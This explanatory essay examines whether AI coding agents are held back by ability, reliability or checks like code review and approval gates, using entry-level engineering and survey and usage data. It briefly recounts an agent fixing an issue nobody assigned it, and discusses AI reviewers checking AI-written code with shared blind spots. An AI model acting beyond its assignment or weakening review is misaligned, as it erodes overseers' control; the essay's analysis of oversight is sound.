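# Are AI Coding Agents Limited by Ability or by Reliability and Safety Checks? The Case of Entry-Level Software Engineering

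## The claim and the terms it uses

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task, edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. The main products are recent. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* dates Anthropic's Claude Code to February 2025 and GitHub Copilot's agent to May 2025. The models these products use have improved quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problems from open-source software, the best models solved about a third of the problems in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later.

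Agents now complete tasks that take a skilled person hours or days, but companies mostly still have a person review the work before it reaches customers. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Ship* (November 2026) that most teams want a person to approve every change, while announcing a product that approves some changes without one.

People disagree about why companies still employ entry-level software engineers. One view is that AI coding agents have enough ability to do the job but aren't reliable enough, and that the need to check for their mistakes is what now stops companies from giving it to them. Others blame excessive caution, or think the agents still can't do important parts of the job. All sides talk about ability, reliability and safety checks, but they often mean different things by these words. Following one small job through a software company makes the differences easier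 to see.

### One bug, from report to release

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that a discount code takes money off twice if she reloads the payment page. Someone at the company writes this up as an issue, an entry in the team's list of things to fix, and assigns it to a person or an agent. GitHub tells its users to assign Copilot an issue as they would a teammate and expect a tested pull request back. Occasionally an agent fixes an issue that nobody assigned to it. O'Reilly recounts a case at Anthropic in which one employee's agent found and fixed an issue that a colleague had not got round to. The colleague found out when her own agent detected the change.

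A person usually still decides what counts as "fixed." The source code may not show, for example, whether the discount should survive a reload or the customer should have to enter the discount code again.

The agent then searches the program for the code that applies discounts, changes it, writes a test that reloads the page and checks the total, runs the other tests and repairs whatever it broke. It often works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without affecting real systems. At Anthropic, a second agent reads the change afresh before any colleague sees it, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026).

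The next step is a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that the author submits for approval before it joins the main program. Automated tests run on it again. In code review, someone other than the author then reads the pull request and approves it or asks for changes. According to Wang and colleagues, review is meant to find problems before they reach users and to spread knowledge of the program across the team. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it. In effect, the discount fix needs attention from both the person who requested it and a reviewer, even if neither writes any code.

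Practice varies most at this step. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a pipeline that sorts issues, plans and builds overnight but leaves every merge to a person. On the Claude Code team, an automatic classifier decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals, and changes to some parts of the program always need a person's approval. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had begun letting an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the library's own maintainers. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that month, covered in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code the agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently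 applied standards for reviewing such code. A seller of AI review tools sponsored the survey, and organisations that rely on agents' reviews may still have a person give the final approval.

After approval, the fix joins the main program and goes out to users, usually in stages. The Claude Code team puts a new change behind a switch, tries it on Anthropic's own employees, releases it gradually and keeps a way to undo it quickly. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble. Agents have begun to help at this stage too. Kiro's *Human standards*, guidance from the makers of a coding agent, recommends letting the agent monitor the release and start on a repair if something gets worse. An agent can therefore diagnose the discount bug, write the fix, test it and do a first review, while a person typically decides what the right behaviour is, approves the change and is accountable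 for it if customers lose money.

### Ability and reliability

Ability, or capability, is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds, and how little harm it does when it fails.

A more able agent can be less reliable, as an invented example shows. Two agents each attempt the same hundred bugs many times, and each fixes 80% on average. Agent A always fixes the same 80 bugs and always fails on the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of fixing any bug on each try. Over five tries, B has a 99.97% chance of fixing a given bug at least once (1 − 0.2⁵), but only a 33% chance of fixing it all five times (0.8⁵). For A, both figures average 80% across the hundred bugs. Engineers call the chance of at least one success in *k* tries pass@k and the chance of success in all *k* tries pass^k. B is abler by pass@k, but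 A is far more reliable by pass^k. A may well be the one a company can use with less supervision, because the team can learn which bugs to give it, whereas somebody has to check every fix from B.

Repetition is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up when a tool fails or someone rewords the request), predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong) and safety, which here means only a limit on how bad the failures get. An agent that sometimes leaves the discount bug unfixed could have the same success rate as one that sometimes deletes the orders database. The paper treats all four properties as separate from raw capability, which leaves open whether reliability and capability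 improve together in practice.

### Three kinds of check

"Safety checks" can refer to at least three things, which different people impose for different reasons.

*Developer restrictions* are limits that AI developers build into a model or attach to its release. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing severe risks, required protections against misuse and theft for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Restrictions like these address catastrophic risks and have almost no bearing on whether a routine software change, such as a discount fix, is released.

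*Permission limits* govern what an agent may touch or do without asking. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code stresses that the program around the model enforces these limits. Instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts, but they don't change what the program allows. By default, GitHub holds back some automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person approves them, because those workflows may have access to passwords and keys. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more generally that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Its scale runs from the user as operator, who makes the plan and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The same model can be used at any of these levels.

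The remaining kind, *company checks*, covers what a company does to any change before customers get it, such as tests, code review and sign-off. Most of these checks predate AI. It can be hard to find out which ones a firm applies. In March 2026, *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an Amazon executive planned to require senior engineers' sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, after a run of outages. Amazon replied that it had no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

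These categories overlap somewhat. Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates* shows companies how to turn a sign-off rule into a script that runs before the agent acts and can allow the action, block it or ask a person. The script turns a company check into a permission limit. Still, loosening one kind of limit has little effect on the others. For example, a developer could let Claude Code edit files without asking, but the pull request would still have to wait for a reviewer.

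Some checks exist because law or accountability requires them, not because agents make mistakes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets low-risk changes through without human review but excludes engineers' changes to code covered by US financial-reporting rules. A more reliable agent would not by itself remove that exclusion. The claim is about the checks that *unreliability* requires, so the total must leave out any that law or accountability demands.

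### Why the entry-level job became the test case

An entry-level software engineer is someone in the first years of work who gets small, defined tasks that senior colleagues review. Fixing the discount bug would be a suitable task. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that review kept up, without anyone planning for it, because seniors could read code faster than juniors could write it. An agent writes a thousand lines in seconds, but people still read at the same speed as before.

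The agent's task and the junior's look much alike. Each gets an issue, returns a pull request, makes mistakes and has a reviewer. But the junior also does things that never show up in the pull request, such as asking questions, including whether anyone actually wants the discount to survive a reload. Agents do some of this too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warned that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

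Another is learning the system. A junior who has fixed the payment page still knows something about it a month later, and in a few years can review other people's changes to it. So the hour a senior engineer spends on a junior's pull request also helps train another senior engineer. An hour spent on an agent's pull request doesn't, though it may improve the tests or the written instructions.

The job also involves responsibility. Kiro's guidance states that engineers own the code that ships under their names, whatever generated it, and Osmani observes that nobody can page a model at three in the morning. Juniors carry little of this responsibility at first and more each year. It looks more like a social role that companies have so far given only to people than an *ability* that agents lack, though this is arguable.

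AI developers helped make the entry-level job a measure of AI ability, although they meant a researcher's job. An earlier Anthropic policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do this. The evaluation group METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The survey is thin evidence about whether a model can do a job, and the need to rely on it suggests that the tests of the time captured jobs poorly. The policy's next version, from 24 February, refers instead to large, top-tier research teams, according to Business Today's *AI that can replace entire research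 teams* (2026). Public worry about junior hiring has still kept attention on the entry-level engineer.

### The claim in testable form

Three views compete:

- Reliability sets the limit. Brooker (2026), in *It's time to be right*, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, put this forward in April as a hypothesis: defect rates will restrict the opportunity for agents more than capabilities will.
- People are needlessly cautious. Anthropic's February study found a "deployment overhang", its term for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise.
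- Agents still lack abilities the job needs. Osmani, otherwise an enthusiast, doubts that models will soon notice the requirement nobody wrote down, and leaves to people the judgement of whether a change is worth making at all.

Changing one factor at a time would help show whether ability or checking limits coding agents. If checking is the main limit, companies would hand over far more work once checking became much easier, even if the agents' ability stayed the same. Greater ability would change little if the checks stayed the same.

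| View | Ability fixed, checking becomes cheap | Checks fixed, ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability sets the limit | Companies hand over far more | Pull requests pile up; companies hand over little more |
| People are needlessly cautious | Some increase, though companies could safely have handed over more already | Slow growth, as people gain experience |
| Agents lack abilities | Little change; companies reject unsuitable work sooner | Companies hand over far more |

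"Handing over" also needs a measure, because a company can always hand over more work by accepting more breakage. One measure comes from the Claude Code team, which counts human approvals and comments per pull request, records how long each pull request waits for a person, and tracks the rates of incidents and reverts (changes the team had to undo). If those rates rise, handing over the work has not saved time.

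Meta has come fairly close to running the experiment in which checking takes little effort. Its system, RADAR, scores each code change for risk, has a language model review it, and approves it if it passes. When Meta moved the risk cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, RADAR's approval rate rose to about 60%, and by May 2026 it had put more than 331,000 changes into the codebase. No agent had to get better at writing code for that to happen, which supports the reliability view. But one of the main sources of these changes was a tool for chores such as deleting unused code and moving to newer frameworks. Meta also reports that RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as the rest, though this is less impressive because RADAR selects low-risk changes.

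Teams may also be able to check code with less effort by relying more on tests than on reading it. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports that a workflow with heavy testing and no review produced much higher quality than any workflow Luu knew of that relied on review. Infrastructure as Code (2026) relays a similar experience from engineers rewriting old systems. They first built tests from what the old system actually did, and could then let several agents work in parallel. Both are anecdotes from people who are unusually good at testing.

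The evidence on the opposite case, where ability rises and checks stay fixed, is so far mostly opinion. In the survey Kerner covers, respondents described the pile-up that the reliability view predicts. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

Both experiments have trouble separating ability from checking, because the same kind of model now often writes and checks the code. On the Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share reverted fell by over 40%. Better reviewing or better code could explain the fall in reverts. A model that gets better at finding bugs makes checking easier, but it is also more able in the ordinary sense. A fair test therefore requires holding the writing agent fixed and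 reporting what made checking easier.

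## The case that unreliability sets the limit

People who hold this view usually grant that agents can do remarkable work. Brooker calls himself extremely optimistic about the future of software, but he hypothesizes that defects will limit agents more than capabilities will, both in programming and in other knowledge work. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay, similarly complains that analysts study the peak performance of AI models when companies depend on their typical performance.

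### Who can use an agent that makes mistakes

Brooker sorts agents by how often users run into defects and how serious those defects are, then asks who would use each kind.

| | Minor defects | Serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent defects | People who can live with sloppy output, as in one-off scripts, experiments and basic interfaces | Almost nobody, apart from a few true believers and early adopters |
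| Rare defects | Everybody | Experts who can review, debug and operate the result |

Rare but serious defects matter most for the entry-level job. An agent might fix two hundred bugs correctly and then, while repairing a discount code, introduce a bug that charges every customer twice, so someone who understands the payment system has to read all its work. Brooker notes that debugging often takes much more understanding than writing the code did. A senior engineer can get a lot out of such an agent, but a beginner can't use it safely and the company can't let it work unsupervised. It may therefore take over the code that juniors used to write without reducing the amount of code seniors have to review.

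Brooker also describes an agent's results as a distribution, with impressive successes in the right tail and defects in the left. He thinks the left tail gets too little attention and probably matters more to anyone serving real customers. One reason could be that the damage from a bad bug fix isn't limited to the value of fixing the bug. In an invented example, a correct fix saves a company $200 of an engineer's time, and one fix in a thousand causes an outage that costs $300,000. The 999 good fixes save $199,800, so the outage leaves the company about $100,000 worse off. Halving the outage rate would be worth about $150 per fix, close to the $200 that a correct fix saves.

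He distrusts pass@10 for the same reason. One success in ten tries means little to him if the other nine had serious errors that are hard to notice. He would like benchmarks to record how serious each failure is.

Brooker's employer, Amazon's cloud business AWS, sells remedies for the problem he describes. In the same talk, he promotes AWS's coding agent Kiro, as well as tools that restrict what an agent can do and tools for reasoning formally about code. He gives no measurements to support his hypothesis.

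His grid also deliberately combines the agent's ability with the difficulty of the work, so an agent may have a high defect rate simply because the work is beyond it. Brooker's claim is distinct from the lack-of-ability view only when an agent can already do the task but sometimes gets it wrong. *AI's Reliability Gap* tends to blur this distinction. Its evidence includes AA-Briefcase, a test built from long office projects, on which the best model succeeded 3% of the time, which looks like a lack of ability.

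### The lesson from aviation and nuclear power

Engineers in dangerous industries have long distinguished reliability from good average performance. According to Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, certifying a system in these fields requires showing that it behaves consistently, that it degrades predictably under stress and that its failures stay within bounds. US aviation rules aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and require flight-critical software to run deterministically. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. An average success rate would reveal almost nothing about any of this. The Princeton group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

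The group concludes that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much autonomy it has. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a person reviewed the output before it took effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when unattended. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unattended work in high-stakes settings requires three to five "nines", or 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, though they call their findings tentative.

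If an agent produces twenty changes a day with 90% reliability, two are bad on average, and if nobody can predict which two, a reviewer has to read all twenty. At 99.9%, one bad change turns up every fifty working days, and the reviewer has to read a thousand changes to find it. Many companies would stop reviewing at that point and rely on undoing the occasional mistake, though a bank moving customers' money might continue reviewing.

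The idea of bounding failure also applies to software that is less critical than an aeroplane's, even though an online shop can often reverse a bad release quickly and few shops would pay for aviation's methods. A company can let even a rather unreliable agent work unsupervised if it knows the agent can do little damage. For example, an agent that fails one time in ten inside a sandbox wastes only computing time.

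*READY or Not* (September 2026) turns this into a procedure. A company states the reliability a workflow needs, compares policies for human oversight, picks the cheapest one that meets the target, and then confirms the choice on new cases. Systems that performed similarly on their own supported quite different combinations of reliability and human review. This fits the claim that an agent's average success rate doesn't determine how much supervision it needs.

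### What teams with working agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, which first appeared in December 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents what gets in their way. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners online between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 of 306 valid survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. They recruited through Berkeley events and courses, social media and their own professional contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people in those circles.

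The survey asked respondents to rank five kinds of challenge. 38% put core technical performance first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for transparency and governance. These rankings support unreliability over safety rules as the main limit.

However, only 29 people answered the question, and the percentages represent eleven, five and one of them. If technical performance and compliance were really equally common answers, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eleven to five about a fifth of the time. The categories also don't separate reliability from other concerns. "Core technical performance" covers speed, scale and computing resources as well as reliability, and the compliance category includes winning users' trust through reliability.

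How the teams used their agents is better evidence than how they ranked their problems. Of 60 systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a predefined workflow instead of letting them plan freely. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Three teams kept agents in sandboxed or simulated environments, and one put an extra layer of software between its agent and its production systems. Only one team let an agent explore without constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

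Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability to keep control. If that's right, these agents could do more than their owners allow, and the owners restrict them because they can't rely on the results. But some interviewees gave other reasons for the limits. Teams also limited the number of steps because problems were complex or because long runs took too much time. In five of the 20 cases, fitting agents into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements restricted what the agents could do or where the team could use them.

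Other writers have read the same findings differently. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes agents' limited autonomy to gaps in capability, then describes those gaps as a lack of the reliability needed for extended autonomous work. The two explanations are easy to confuse when nobody has measured how often the agent succeeds on repeated attempts. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) defends employees whose bosses blame them for resisting new tools, arguing that it is rational to avoid unreliable tools.

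That essay also treats coding agents as an exception, and Pan and colleagues give a reason. Coding agents can compile a program and run its tests, whereas an agent handling insurance approvals may get no feedback on a mistake for a long time. The ten-step figure covers agents in banking, healthcare and many other fields, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of coding agents. The pipeline Hutchison describes, for instance, plans and builds software overnight.

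Later surveys mostly agree that quality is a serious obstacle, but vendors ran several of them and the questions vary. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which drew 1,340 responses in November and December 2025, found that 32% named quality as a top barrier to production, ahead of slow responses at 20%. In firms with more than 2,000 employees, security came second at 24.9%. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026) surveyed over 500 technical leaders in late 2025, who named integration (46%), data quality (42%) and change management (39%) as challenges in scaling agents up across a company. Those challenges may differ from the reasons for not leaving an agent unsupervised. In April and May 2026, Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) found that 41% of 554 agent users ran into issues at least daily. They ranked keeping track of an agent's state, debugging and cost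 as the biggest blockers.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let them make some production changes on automated evaluations alone or were building towards doing so within a year. The figure had been 75% in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Among respondents whose organisations tested agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail customers in the past year. Such failures would justify keeping human approval, though the survey doesn't establish why respondents became more cautious. It had only 140 self-selected respondents, and different people answered each month, so some of the change may be due to who replied.

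Companies in other industries still limit what agents do where mistakes have serious consequences. In November, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) described two examples. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers make the decisions. DBS Bank uses a chain of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis.

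### Human engineers make mistakes too

Companies employ engineers who write bugs, so they may have no reason to expect more of agents. As a reader's comment under *AI's Reliability Gap* points out, nearly everything in software development after the first draft of the code exists to deal with human error, and the same process, with AI in more of the roles, might handle agents' errors.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) compared how often code from agents and from people later needed fixing. They followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days, looking for later changes that fixed a problem the original had introduced. A language model judged each possible fix, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ones. Confirmed fixes followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within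 the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agents dated from roughly the first half of 2025, which is old for this field.

Other comparisons find smaller differences, or differences in the agents' favour. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents and people generally introduced bugs at rates that did not differ significantly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company produced more new features as well as more fixes after merging AI-labelled pull requests. Once the study allowed for this overall rise in activity, the extra fixing came to 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain code patterns associated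 with security problems.

The kind of task also seems to matter. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous and Chowdhury, 2026) found that agents working on Python projects broke compatibility with existing code in 3.45% of pull requests, less often than people did. The agents' rate was 6.72% when they restructured existing code and 9.35% on routine chores, so companies that give agents chores first are starting them on work where they break compatibility more often.

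These results count against a crude version of the reliability view, in which agents make far more mistakes than people, but they don't show that an agent needs no more checking than a junior engineer. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only merged changes, so any bad work that reviewers rejected is missing. An earlier study they cite found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests, and such uneven reviewing could distort the comparison in the other direction. Their human baseline consists of contributors to popular projects, who aren't necessarily beginners. Their sample also had only 130 pull requests from Claude Code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that counting pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters detectable from individual code changes.

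Even with equal error rates, a company might have reasons to watch an agent more closely, including accountability. Agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the generated code, according to research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite. The person who answers for a mistake therefore didn't write the code and has good reason to read it first. Agents did open about 70% of the confirmed fixes to their own merged changes, but a person may well have noticed the bug and assigned the repair. Better reliability wouldn't make the agent responsible, but it would make it much easier for a person to accept responsibility.

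People also learn from their mistakes. *AI's Reliability Gap* estimates that a clever person can pick up a new task in hours or days, whereas a model may need months and millions of dollars. For coding agents this overstates the difference, since a team can add a test or a written instruction the same afternoon. Model upgrades are a bigger problem for the reviewer. A senior engineer who has watched a junior for a year knows which of her changes need a careful read, but a year spent watching an agent is a less dependable guide after its model is upgraded. Pan and colleagues found that newer models sometimes broke working agents, which forced some teams to keep older models running alongside the new ones.

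Agents may also all make the same mistake. Ten juniors have different blind spots, but ten copies of one model may share theirs, and so may an AI reviewer that runs on the same model. Suppose a coding agent puts a serious bug into 5% of changes and the reviewer catches four out of five. If their blind spots are unrelated, 1% of changes go out with a serious bug. If the reviewer misses whatever the coding agent missed, the figure stays at 5%. The commenter suggests using different models for writing, testing and reviewing, with only limited shared context. How much that helps depends on how much the models' mistakes differ, which studies that compare only average defect rates don't measure.

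## The case that people give agents less freedom than they could use

A model upgrade can also leave a reviewer distrusting an agent that has improved, because her experience is with the older version. People who think companies are too cautious believe this is common. They argue that users approve each step and hand over only small tasks largely out of habit, although the agents could safely do more. Their main evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which described a deployment overhang.

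### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, including how long the agent works and when a person steps in. It sees only single tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, through its public API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of these calls and had Claude judge how risky each one was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person was involved.

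A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the product about ten times. Someone who approves every action in advance has little need to interrupt. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop doing this and instead watch the agent, stepping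 in when something goes wrong.

On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

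### Does the overhang follow?

Anthropic argues that if ability alone determined how long agents ran, the longest turns would have jumped with each new model. They lengthened smoothly instead, which suggests that users were slowly learning to trust models that could already have run for longer. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It also cites METR's estimate that one of Anthropic's models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

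The smooth rise is fairly weak evidence of an overhang. Users take weeks to move to a new model and find out what it can do, so a rise caused entirely by better models might look smooth too, particularly in Anthropic's seven-day averages. The product was also improving over the same months. Unused running time is an overhang only if agents would produce acceptable work in it, and the study doesn't report how the longest turns ended. The doubled success rate among Anthropic's staff suggests that ability rose too, in which case they may have intervened less simply because they had less to correct.

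Running time is also a poor measure of how much someone has handed over. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which shortens a turn without changing the task or the user's trust. An agent might need twenty minutes for a job that would take a person five hours, so Anthropic rightly warns against comparing its turn lengths directly with METR's estimate. Many turns end because the agent stops by itself. In 35% of those cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% to ask for missing passwords or access.

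From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because its user base had doubled by mid-February and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. That is plausible, but changes in who was using the product, and for what, could also explain some of the earlier rise. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, sees a rebound in the same chart when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which would make the trend look more closely tied to model releases.

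More recent data also show an effect of new models on turn length. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the outside analytics firm Jellyfish Research, combines Claude Code usage records with GitHub activity. The 99.9th percentile turn length for Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes, with no clear upward trend. For its successor, Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April 2026. If growing trust were the main cause of longer turns, they should have lengthened while the model stayed the same. But the new model ended up within the old one's range, so the spike may have come from users experimenting. These figures include idle time, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's. One agent was recorded as running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

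Users may also have good reasons for limiting an agent's freedom. Their most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise in auto-approval could partly be because users who have bad experiences quit before reaching 750 sessions, leaving a more trusting group. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may just be people adjusting their settings.

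Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it earns more when agents do more work. The study also recommends against rules that would require a person to approve every action. That doesn't make the data wrong, and Anthropic lists most of these weaknesses itself. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high, although customers may also review work later in ways that Anthropic can't see. The low share of irreversible actions could mean either that most supervision guards against mistakes that are easy to undo or that people keep agents away from dangerous work.

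The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, where a person can answer the agent. They exclude unattended agents in automated pipelines, which probably have the most autonomy. So the gap between what agents could do and what people let them do may be smaller than it appears from the turn lengths.

### How usage changed during 2026

People can quickly change how they use agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI employees and contractors, examined use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), that share had reached 25.6% by June, which implies roughly 3% in January. More than 10% of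 users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

This caution doesn't seem very persistent. But the figures count requests, whether or not the agent succeeded, and a model estimated the human hours from a 0.1% sample of users. The models also improved during those months, so the trend alone can't separate growing trust from growing ability.

Comparing groups that can use the same product avoids part of this problem. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* reports that fewer than 1% of ordinary consumers use agents like Codex, compared with 17% inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. It concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation supports it. All three groups have much the same technology, so ability can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI's employees are unusual in being able to ask the people who built the agent for help,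 and most consumers have no software to write. The figures also count everyone who uses agents, whether or not they leave them unsupervised.

How much freedom people give agents may depend more on their knowledge of the task than on their willingness to take risks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. When a user seemed expert in the subject of the task, each prompt led the agent to take about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

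An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce can hand over more of the work than someone with only a vague idea of the result. If this explains the pattern, telling novices to trust the agent more wouldn't help them much. However, Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and people may look more expert when a session is going well.

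OpenAI's researchers are a useful test because they have had every chance to get used to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates, published by OpenAI in November, of how often agents finished research tasks at the company without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

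So even at a company where almost everyone uses agents, more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks either failed or involved a person's help. Results also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. Excessive caution across the board would not obviously produce a difference that large. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, but the figures don't separate those from the ones that rescued a failing task.

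### Do developers' safety measures make agents worse at coding?

"Safety is holding agents back" can also mean that developers deliberately make their models less capable. In October 2026 the Chinese AI lab Moonshot provided an unusually direct measurement of this. It was about to release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and did not want it to be more capable of cyberattacks than the models already freely available.

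*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising as a side effect of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and then tested the model on writing working attacks against recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The released version solved 81% of the test tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks left in.

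The removals doubled the share of attacks the model failed to produce, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still produced the other 81%. The previous model, K3, had produced only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Performance on ordinary coding doesn't seem to have dropped much. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. But K3.1 Pro also had far more reinforcement learning than K3, so the improvement shows only that any loss was smaller than the gain from the extra training. To measure the loss, Moonshot would have to run both versions of K3.1 Pro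 on the same ordinary coding tests. Maier describes such a comparison only for attacks.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data had only minor effects on its general capabilities. This is only limited evidence that removing security material would do little harm, because hacking is much closer to a programmer's job than biology is. If removing it does harm ordinary work, the harm would probably show up first in security tasks, such as reproducing a reported vulnerability to confirm that a fix works.

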